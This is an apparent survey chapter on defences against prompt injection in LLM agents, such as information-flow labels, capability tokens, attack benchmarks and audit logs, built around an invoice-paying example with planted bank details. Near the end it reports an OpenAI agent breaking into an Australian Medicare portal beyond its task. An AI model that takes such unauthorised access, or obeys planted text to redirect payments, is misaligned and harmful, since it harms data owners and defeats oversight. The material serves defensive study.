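Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter. Each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it. They found, too, that the interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text, the kind of error that could let an attacker's account number through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as exception handling, prevent strong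 guarantees about information flow, and it recommended a small language designed for security.

LLMbda is a language of this kind, with a proof of *noninterference*, which means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change any output labelled trusted. If Maria's agent runs twice with the same request and ledger but different emails, every trusted value must come out the same both times. So if the payment tool accepts only accounts labelled trusted, whoever wrote the emails can't have chosen the account.

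The theorem has to allow for two complications. Models answer partly at random, so it compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single results. An email may also affect whether a run finishes at all, for instance by causing a refusal, and the theorem permits this. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the two runs don't finish. Let Δ be the statistical distance between their trusted outcomes, which is half the sum of the differences in probability across all outcomes. Then:

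Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

If 10% of runs fail to finish with one email and 20% with the other, Δ is at most 0.15. If every run finishes, Δ is zero. A planted email might therefore stop a payment but couldn't redirect one.

Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including those a model writes while the agent is running. They also verified the interpreter that calls the model, which rules out faults like those in CaMeL's interpreter. People can still make mistakes when they label the data sources or decide which tools need checks.

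The test agent, Randori, avoids the leak through retries by practising on an artificial copy of the environment. The model writes a program, tries it on the copy and corrects it until it works, and only then runs it on real data. Error messages during practice can't carry an attacker's text because no outside data has reached the agent yet.

### Permission for a single call

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was a capability, a token that names a resource and also carries the right to use it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, combine this idea with a check on where each argument came from:

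1. The agent proposes a payment and states a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks the purpose, the steps that must come first, and the sources of protected arguments.
3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action and resource. In the sample banking policy, the token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.
4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

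The policy's author marks the user's request and selected application fields as trusted. AgentCap refuses a protected argument whose value appears only in untrusted content. If Maria's company marks the ledger as trusted, call A passes even when an email supplied the supplier's name, because the ledger contains the account. Call B fails. The sample policy protects only the recipient, so call C passes unless the company also protects the amount. Call D fails if the company also protects the mail tool's recipient.

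This check is easier than following every computation, but weaker. It shows that a trusted source contains the value, but not that the source supports using it here. Even when the amount is protected, an inflated figure of €4,800 might pass because the ledger records €4,800 for a different supplier.

AgentCap's tokens are also less specific than Hardy's capabilities, which would name one supplier's account. The tokens name the action and a general resource, such as transfers from the bank account, but not the recipient or the amount. Trusted software around the tools has to keep those details unchanged between the check and the payment.

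Garby and colleagues treat a capability as a trusted value that a tool requires before it acts. Even with such capabilities, an email could influence which supplier the agent pays. Capabilities prevent an outsider from adding a new account, but they don't record why the agent chose an account it was already allowed to pay. Integrity labels do, so the two methods work well together.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which an attacker could exploit to stop the agent from working. The score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused call reduces it by 30%, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. With these settings, one refused call lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes before it can make a payment.

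### The reported results

All four designs have results on AgentDojo, but the tests differ in their tasks, attacks and policies, so the table can't rank the designs:

| Design and source | Date and model | Tasks | Successful attacks | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fides, Costa and colleagues | 2025, GPT-4o | All four suites | 0 | 41% to 59%, depending on the suite |
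| Fides, Kolluri and colleagues | 2026, o3-mini | All four suites | Assumed to be 0 by design | 50.1% without human help |
| CaMeL, rerun by Garby and colleagues | 2026, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Randori, Garby and colleagues | 2026, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 2 of 432 | 75% |
| AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 2026, GPT-4o | All four suites | 5.09% | 78.35% |
| AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 2026, GPT-5.4 | All four suites | 0 of 949 | 7.2 points below the unprotected agent |

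The 2026 tests of Fides supersede the GPT-4o figures, although o3-mini is also an old model by now. The CaMeL reruns are newer than the evaluation by its designers but cover only the banking suite. That suite has 16 user tasks, so the completion rates for CaMeL and Randori are uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points either way.

With its policy checks switched off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and only one of 240 attacks succeeded. Most of its protection in this test therefore came from making its plan before reading any data. Garby and colleagues estimate that in about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never include. The checks are still worth having because a real attacker could target the values a plan does use.

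AgentCap tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo under the same policy. Some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect or fields that nobody had labelled. No attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded, but the same gaps remained, so a different attack might get through.

### When the email has to decide

An agent can't plan some tasks until it has read the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contained, and data-dependent otherwise. By their count, 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Maria's request is also data-dependent if the company's records don't show which bills have arrived.

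Separating the models doesn't help if the plan lets the document's contents determine which tools the agent calls. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the CaMeL reruns without policy checks, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. An attacker could then choose the tools by planting text in the file, and two attacks succeeded across the two models tested.

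Such tasks can be completed only if someone relaxes the rule. Endorsement is an authorised decision to let low-integrity data influence a protected action, by changing a value's label from U to T. LLMbda makes each endorsement an explicit step in the program, so a reviewer can find it. Garby and colleagues prove that no endorsement can cause a secret to leak, because the step changes only the integrity label. But endorsing a value removes its integrity guarantee, which Maria needs to protect her payments.

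The effect depends on what the company endorses. Suppose the ledger lists 60 suppliers, and ordinary code endorses a supplier's name from an email only if it matches one of them. The attacker then has 60 choices, or about 5.9 bits of influence. Since the ledger still supplies the account and the amount, the worst result is that the company pays a real debt at the wrong time, provided it also guards against paying the same invoice twice. Endorsing a yes/no answer to "Has this supplier changed banks?" allows only one bit, but a false "yes" could send money to a thief. Zhou and Zhang's warning about one-word answers applies here, so the source must have the right to settle the question.

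In Randori, the planning model decides what to endorse and writes the endorsements into the program before any outside data arrives, so text planted in that data can't prompt the model to add one. Removing the model's ability to endorse reduced task completion from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5.

Both successful attacks on Randori depended on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers met the same case and placed it outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of information-flow control, since stopping the attack requires judging the file's contents. This limit is serious for an accounts department because invoices specify whom to pay.

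Garby and colleagues reply that endorsements can't weaken secrecy, that the model writes them before it reads anything, and that the host can restrict them. These are good reasons to prefer an explicit endorsement to a hidden gap in the tracking, but they don't justify letting the planning model decide which documents can determine where the company's money goes. The finance department could keep that decision for itself by listing in advance which values the model may endorse.

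A person can also endorse data. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of Fides whose planner can see the labels and policies and can ask the user to endorse a hidden text. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but the user then has only one chance to notice an eleventh task that an attacker has added.

They also argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate how much work these designs block. Researchers often count a task as failed if a protected agent would need human approval, but assume an unprotected agent may do anything. When a person could approve blocked calls, Fides completed 75.7% of AgentDojo tasks with o4-mini and needed an average of 36.8 interventions across the whole set, while Prudentia completed 73.2% and needed 19.2. On WASP, a set of web-browsing tests in which no user task depends on untrusted text, Prudentia stopped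 every attack and needed no approvals.

### False answers and wrong labels

An attacker may be able to do harm without a forbidden tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction for the reading model to produce an empty summary. The agent still sends the right kind of message to the right person, so every label check passes, but the summary is useless. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted. The agent then couldn't send a summary of any untrusted email.

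For Maria, a false summary could cause a wrong payment later. The agent might report that a supplier has confirmed its new bank details when the only evidence is the attacker's email. If she believes the report and updates the ledger, the attacker's account becomes trusted data. An interface could reduce this risk by showing the source beside each claim. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying labels and origins in requests for human approval, and the same information would be useful in ordinary answers.

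The guarantees also depend on correct labels. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a reasonable way to test the rule, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The zero in the table shows that Fides blocks these attacks when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often people would label real data correctly.

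Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reply that labels and policies are at least explicit, so people can review them. Their software also searches a policy for conflicting rules and dangerous combinations of permissions. In a customer-service policy, it found that conflicting rules had made one permission impossible to obtain. They concede that this analysis can't correct for a source wrongly marked as trusted.

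Costa and colleagues mention that a system could raise a document's label from U (untrusted) to T (trusted) after a prompt-injection classifier has checked it, but they warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantee. They are right, because if an attacker's text got past the classifier, the system would treat it as trusted everywhere.

Labels can also become wrong when a company changes how it collects data. Maria's company may reasonably trust the ledger while only the finance department can edit it. If the company later lets suppliers update their own bank details through a website, the ledger will hold text from outsiders under a trusted label. An attacker who takes over a supplier's login could then change the supplier's bank account details, and the rule would allow the payment.

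## How much attack do these designs stop, and how much work do they block?

A company choosing among these designs needs to know how often planted text still causes harm and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still finish. Most published figures come from the people who created the design, who also chose the tests. Other researchers have tested a few designs, mostly CaMeL and Progent, and got less favourable results.

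### Tasks that change along the way

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, asked whether defences remain usable when an agent can't plan its whole task in advance. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so a defence can score well there by holding the agent to its first plan. They wrote 60 tasks by hand, covering shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one useful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank may hold a payment above $500 and tell the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's inbox. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

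Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gave 560 attack cases. The team tested ten defences, four of which restrict what the agent may do. Tool Filter selects the permitted tools at the start, and DRIFT plans the calls in advance and uses a model to judge departures from the plan. The other two were CaMeL and Progent. These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
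|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, a filter for suspicious text | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL writes its whole program before reading anything, which doesn't work for these tasks. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of security, since an agent that can't finish any task may never get far enough to be hijacked. Progent can update its policy, but Li and colleagues found that it struggled to choose permissions from a large set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. It did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks when there was no attack.

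AgentDyn shares some authors with DRIFT and PIGuard, so those two rows aren't independent. AgentDyn also instructed the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so its results describe unattended agents. A person could have approved some of the blocked calls.

The attacks in AgentDyn were weak by current standards, as its team acknowledges. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.7% of tasks under the standard attack, which succeeded in 0.9% of cases. Attacks tailored to the scenarios succeeded in only 3.0%. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence of how much work these designs block than of how many attacks they stop.

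### Attacks that use the right tool

Most benchmark attacks try to divert the agent to a different task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks closer to call C, the inflated payment to a genuine supplier. The researchers, working at Amazon, had designed none of the defences they compared. In one of their 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. An agent that accepts the buyer's figure is still doing the assigned task, but it refunds the wrong amount.

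The figures below are averages over five models, each with 1,433 attacked runs per defence. ARGUS allows a call that changes something only if the user's request or content it classifies as normal supports the call.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT's text filter alone | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Full DRIFT | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
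| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent stopped few of these attacks and completed about a fifth fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Its designers had excluded attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs, so this doesn't contradict their results. A policy written from the user's request can allow the refund tool, but it often can't set the amount, because the agent hasn't looked it up yet. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks because the researchers' policies required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, but it completed fewer than one task in seven.

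DRIFT's filter did better on its own than the full system, which adds checks on the plan and the arguments. The filter removes planted text that conflicts with the user's request. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time when the planted text told the agent what to do, and 12.1% of the time when it made a false statement about the current situation, such as the authorised refund total. False statements are harder for the filter to catch because they contain no instruction.

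In every case, the user's request settled the disputed decision or named a record or procedure that did. The test therefore doesn't cover cases like Maria's electricity bill, for which the company may have no such record.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports even weaker protection from shell-level adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. Across 200 combinations of attack and task for each of five models, neither adaptation clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. The Progent adaptation also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with completion data. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations, but a company adapting a design to its own tools can't assume the original results will hold.

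### Attackers who adapt

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three runs, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get past Progent succeeded in 2.6% of cases. The researchers call this one small data point because they used a weak model and a single attack template.

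*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite the planted text over six rounds, told only how often each version succeeded. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, this raised attack success against the PIGuard filter from zero to 28.0%. Fewer attacks succeeded against designs that restrict actions, with rates of 7.7% for Progent and 6.4% for DRIFT. DRIFT's rate under the fixed attack was 2.6%.

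CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Rewording an attack helps little against CaMeL because its checks depend on where a value came from, assuming the company has written the policies correctly. DRIFT is more exposed to rewording because one of its components is a model that judges text.

These tests probably understate the risk for Progent and DRIFT. To save money, the researchers developed their attacks against versions of both that used a cheaper helper model, then measured them against versions that used GPT-4o. They call the resulting rates a lower bound. Their team also overlaps with DRIFT's, so DRIFT's results here aren't independent either.

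Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request left more to a document. With no defence and the fixed attack, 87.5% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini when the user let a document determine the action. The rate was 63.9% when the document supplied only details such as the amount, as with "Pay this week's invoices", and 43.3% when the user specified everything. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds of request, partly because they often allowed only read-only tools when the request left the action open, which also stops an agent from doing legitimate work.

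Narisetty and colleagues argue that the field still lacks a standard, independent test in which attackers adapt to designs of this kind. The evidence is thinnest for Fides, Conseca, AgentCap, ScopeGate, Randori and MetaPermit, whose known results seem to come only from their own designers. Ma and colleagues, who designed MetaPermit, report that in their own tests it completed up to 109% more tasks than two rival defences, including CaMeL.

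### Attempted, blocked and executed calls

A figure for "attacks" may count calls the model proposed, calls a policy blocked, or calls that did harm. Zhang and colleagues counted all three in a sample of their runs. With Progent and the model GLM-5, the agent proposed 64 calls that served the attacker. Progent blocked 5, and 52 attacks succeeded, so at least 7 calls got past Progent without causing the harm the researchers were testing for.

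Counting only proposed calls would make Progent look worse than it was. Counting only successful attacks could overstate its protection, because in 13% to 16% of the sampled runs with Progent, the planted text never appeared in the agent's record. The researchers attribute this to Progent blocking other actions, which sent the agent off course, so the user's task may have failed along with the attack.

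### What zero successes can establish

None of the 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate, the per-call check that Mellafe Zuvic built, got through. Suppose those attempts were a random sample of what attackers try, and each had the same chance *p* of success. The chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)⁴⁸. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

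(1 − p)⁴⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.061

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. For larger samples, the upper bound is approximately 3/n, so AgentCap's zero successes in 949 cases give a bound of about 0.3%.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because the attempts weren't a random sample. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the 48 attempts himself, and an attacker would look for one he missed. Benchmark cases also resemble one another; AgentDyn's 560, for example, reuse 28 attacker goals. Zero successes in 560 independent cases would give a bound of 0.5%, but if the cases provided only as much information as 28 independent ones, the bound would be about 10%.

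An attack success rate of zero may also be due to the model rather than the defence. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack in a selection of existing cases succeeded against any configuration, including the one with no defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may represent a single successful attack.

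A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, as the theorem for LLMbda does. But the proof is about a model of the system, and it applies to the real system only if every effect passes through the checkpoint. Suppose Maria's supplier lookup starts sending each query to an outside data company. The host still checks the call correctly, but the disclosure happens inside the tool, where the host can't detect it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can change in this way while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. They suggest giving each tool an effect contract, which lists the resources it may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. The check will still miss any effect that the contract omits.

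### A permission that loses its limits

Restrictions can also disappear between components that each work correctly. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice:

1. The written policy correctly records both the summary and the recipient.
2. The system issues a credential for the task, but reduces the policy to a general permission to send mail.
3. The agent asks the mail service to send something to Bob.
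4. The service finds that the credential is genuine and permits sending mail, so it sends the message.

The policy was right and the service validated the credential correctly, but the limits on recipient and content never reached the service. Maria's company could make the same mistake when it lets her agent email the ledger to the auditor. If the mail token grants a general permission to send mail and nothing else checks the recipient, call D succeeds.

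Zhou and Zhang state the condition that an implementation has to meet:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E gives every effect those controls allow, and α translates the effects into the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In the mail example, ⟦P⟧ contains one message to Alice, but the controls also allow a message to Bob, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to him.

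Software can check the condition if people write the policy and the tools' effects in a suitably restricted formal language. The translation α must not leave out any possible effect, and the tools must not be able to bypass the controls. If the policy limits totals, the check must cover whole sequences of actions.

An implementation that blocks everything meets the condition perfectly, so a test also has to measure completed work.

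### Counting what remains possible

Ordinary benchmarks record only what an agent did in a particular set of runs, so they miss excessive permissions that the agent never used. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose a benchmark, not yet implemented, that would also measure the unauthorised effects that remain enabled. Each task would come with an explicit grant and separate rules for judging effects, so that any authorised way of doing the task would count as correct. The benchmark would record violations, attempts that the system blocked and permitted plans that it wrongly rejected. It would also introduce timeouts, simultaneous requests and revoked grants, which ordinary successful runs may never include.

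Suppose Maria has 40 invoices to pay for €1,200 each, or €48,000 in total. One set-up permits only those 40 payments. Another permits one payment of up to €5,000 to each of the ledger's 60 suppliers. If the agent behaves well all week, there will be no unauthorised payments under either set-up. But the second would have allowed the agent to pay out up to €300,000 in total, which is €252,000 more than the company owed.

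Dantuluri and Sundi's broker test used a simple version of this measure, the number of actions a compromised sub-agent could reach. A count ignores severity, so the company should also estimate the most damage each enabled action could do. Both measures need a complete list of what the tools can do, because they would miss any hidden effect left off the list.

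## What can an audit trail show about who caused an action?

Suppose call B gets past every check and €1,200 goes to the account named in the email. A week later the real supplier asks for its money. The company's investigators open the log to find out which software made the payment, under whose authority, and what caused it to choose that account.

Identity-management logs usually show which software sent a request, as long as it used its own credentials. They show whose authority the software used only if the company set up delegation so that each entry names both the user and the agent. They rarely show what caused the request, because the services that write these logs never receive the text that the model read.

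### Agents that appear in the log as people

If an agent logs in as its user, the log doesn't even show that software acted. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) gives two examples from its members. Private equity firms use AI assistants to examine companies in merger deals, and the assistants log in to email and document systems as the firms' partners. Insurance companies use agents to decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The members name no firms and give no numbers, so the examples show that this happens in high-stakes work but not how often.

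If one of those claims goes wrong, nobody can tell from the log whether the adjuster or the agent decided it. The practice also makes stolen accounts harder to detect, because security software looks for behaviour that is unusual for a person, and the agent's activity changes what counts as usual.

The OpenID Foundation wants every log entry to contain a verifiable link to both the agent's software and the person or organisation it acts for. It warns that when several agents pass a request along, the last service may see only the last agent. Nested actor claims in a token can record the whole chain, but only if every issuer adds its own part and the last service logs all of them.

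### Two records of the same payment

A conventional record of call B, at a company that does use delegation, might look like this:

```
time      10:04:31
user      Maria
client    Invoice agent
action    Create payment, €1,200, account ending 7714
result    Success
```

An investigator can't tell from this whether the account number came from Maria, the ledger or a stranger. An adequate record would contain much more:

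```
time         10:04:31
user         Maria, login session 5502
agent        Invoice agent, host certificate 81c4, instructions version 7
model        Exact release and sampling settings
delegation   Company → Maria → invoice agent, until 10:10
task         "Pay this week's invoices"
tool         Pay an account, description version 3
arguments    Account ending 7714 (from email 3); €1,200 (from ledger)
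in context   Maria's request; ledger entry 17; emails 1, 2 and 3
policy       Payments, version 11
decision     Allow: the amount is at most €5,000
approval     None required
result       Success, bank reference 90317
```

Investigators can tell from the policy version that the rules in force at 10:04 let the agent pay accounts outside the ledger. The fault was therefore in the policy, which the software enforced correctly. If the audit trail didn't record the version, someone might judge the decision by a stricter policy that the finance department wrote afterwards.

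The other version numbers matter for similar reasons. The OpenID Foundation points out that two agents using the same model with different contexts can behave very differently, and that current systems have no standard way to represent the difference. Tools can also change. Researchers have demonstrated some that looked harmless at first, such as one offering a random fact each day, but later began leaking data.

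Many of these fields correspond to those in Surapani and colleagues' representation of a tool call, which lists the chain of principals, the operation, its target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and the evidence of provenance. They also want the person who delegated the task to be able to contest the result. To contest it, Maria would need to see the decision, the rule behind it and any approval given in her name.

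No single component has all this information. The host has the list of sources in context, the policy decision point has the rule, and the payment server has the outcome. A shared request number would let investigators join their records. The company should also log refused calls, since a refused call B is early evidence that someone has planted instructions in Maria's mail.

### Protecting the record

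An attacker who can edit the log can hide call B. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable, because nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash. For each record r(i), the logging software uses a hash function H to compute and store:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

If someone changes the account number in record 100, h(100) no longer matches. If they recalculate h(100), h(101) no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

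Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every value, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor. If it does this at 10:00 and 11:00, a forger has until 11:00 to alter the record from 10:04. After that, the recalculated values won't match the one the auditor holds. The auditor's copy also exposes a forger who deletes records from the end of the log.

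A hash chain shows whether anyone has changed a record since the software wrote it, but not whether the record was true. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to write to its own log. One of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study deleted its own memory and configuration files when an impostor told it to. Even an agent that can only add entries could write that Maria had approved the new account by phone, and the hash chain would preserve the false entry.

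NIST's tenets also require a record that the agent can't alter. The policy enforcement point can write this record to a machine that the agent's tools can't reach before it forwards the call. If the log is unavailable, the enforcement point should refuse any call that moves money. The record can include the model's own words, but only if they are labelled as model output.

### What Maria can still deny

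Non-repudiation usually depends on digital signatures. If only Maria's device holds a private key, a valid signature from that key is strong evidence that her device signed that exact message. To deny responsibility, she would have to claim that someone else used the device or deceived her.

When an agent makes payments, the person who signs the grant no longer chooses each one. Maria can sign the grant, which lets the agent pay invoices until 10:10, and the host signs the payment to the account ending 7714. The two signatures show that the agent had Maria's authority when it paid, but not that she chose the account. She can therefore accept both as genuine and still deny asking for this payment. The company could hold users responsible for everything their agents do, but that would only decide who bears the loss.

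Her denial would be weaker if she had signed the payment itself, with the account and amount visible, as SUDP requires. She could then say only that she had been misled about whose account it was.

A dishonest user can also blame injection for an action they requested. Suppose Maria tells the agent to pay a friend and later claims that a planted email caused the payment. The fuller record would contradict her claim if the account number appeared only in her own request. It would be less useful if she had sent the email herself from an anonymous address.

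### Re-running the decision

The fuller record shows that email 3 was in the model's context and contained the account number. To test whether the email caused the call, investigators can restore the stored context, remove the email and run the model again. Some guardrails, including the one in *CausalArmor* (2026), use this kind of test while an agent is working.

The test result for call B is predictable because the account number appears only in email 3, so the model could hardly produce it without that email. The result would be the same if an honest supplier had sent its new bank details, so the test can't show that anyone did anything wrong.

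The test is more useful for Thursday's email, in which a dishonest employee of the audit firm got Maria's agent to send the ledger to the auditor. Every argument in the call has a trusted source if the agent took the auditor's address from the company's own records. But if the agent doesn't send the ledger when investigators remove the employee's message, that is good evidence that the message prompted the call.

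Removing a whole document also removes the legitimate information in it. Without the invoices, an agent that relies on them to learn which bills have arrived wouldn't make call A either. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, therefore rewrite outside text instead of deleting it. AttriGuard is a defence for use at run time, and it tests each call before the host executes it:

1. The agent proposes a call, and AttriGuard holds it.
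2. A language model rewrites the tool results so that they keep their facts but have less power to steer the agent. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences, turns commands into reports of what the text states, and weakens claims that an action is necessary.
3. The agent runs again for that one step. It gets the same user request and the same list of its earlier actions, but the rewritten tool results. Keeping the earlier actions fixed stops small differences in planning from building up.
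4. If the second run doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If the tool and arguments match, the call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.

Let p₁ be the probability of a call in the real context, and p₀ its probability in the same context without the steering. He and colleagues define the control effect of the outside text as:

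log p₁ − log p₀

A large value suggests that the text caused the tool call. Providers of commercial models often don't disclose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether an equivalent call appears in the second run.

In tests by He and colleagues, none of the prepared attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, and agents using it completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences. Ahad and colleagues got much worse results, finding no clear difference between how often AttriGuard blocked authorised and unauthorised actions.

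The rewriting also leaves false facts in place. If the planted email states that a supplier has changed banks, the rewritten version still contains the new account number. The second run may then propose the same payment, and AttriGuard would let call B through. The AttriGuard paper also excludes cases in which the user leaves the choice of action entirely to a document that an attacker can edit.

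### Why a re-run may mislead

Models choose their output partly at random, so a single re-run is weak evidence. Suppose the agent sends the ledger in 60% of re-runs with the employee's message and in 6% without it. If the message never makes the call less likely, the chance that the original call depended on it is:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.60 − 0.06) / 0.60 = 0.90

Investigators would need many re-runs to estimate these rates. Even if the agent never sends the ledger in 20 re-runs without the message, the 95% upper confidence bound on p₀ is about 14%.

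Investigators also need the same model for a re-run. The provider may have withdrawn it by the time the investigation begins, and its replacement may not act on planted text that the original acted on. A re-run on the new model would make that text look harmless. The ledger may have changed as well, so the investigators have to replay the stored tool results instead of fetching new ones.

Testing documents one at a time can miss causes when there are several. Suppose two emails contain the same planted instruction, and either would be enough to produce call B. Removing one leaves the other to produce the call, so neither appears to be a cause when tested separately. The investigators would have to remove both together, but ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations, and testing them all with 20 re-runs each would take more than 20,000 runs.

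Asking the model why it made the payment is much easier, but planted text can influence the answer. He et al. warn that a compromised model can invent a justification afterwards. The answer may still lead investigators to a document they can test.

### The Medicare portal

An agent can also break into a system without anyone having told it to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

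| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
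| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI was testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got the Medicare server to run commands sent through its public reporting page, without needing an account or password. The agent read internal files and wrote files to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

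Services Australia didn't detect any of this. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. The agent hadn't logged in, so a log organised by user account would not have recorded a name for it.

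OpenAI's own records connected the breach to a particular run and its task, but nobody examined them for weeks. The company started reviewing old training and evaluation runs only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The review covered billions of runs. OpenAI later said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data using its models and around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

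Another 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information.

The first account was unreliable despite the extra time. According to the September email, the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The company's later statement, relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

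In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites in ways they weren't authorised to. None of the accounts of the incident mentions planted text or a person who asked for the unauthorised access. OpenAI says the model was looking for an answer to its research question. Investigators should therefore not assume that an unauthorised call must come from either the user or an outside attacker.

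### The privacy cost of full records

To re-run a decision, the company has to store everything the model read. For Maria's agent, that means invoices, suppliers' bank details and perhaps a colleague's email about an illness. The log becomes a second copy of her inbox, and people who have no right to open her mail may be able to read it.

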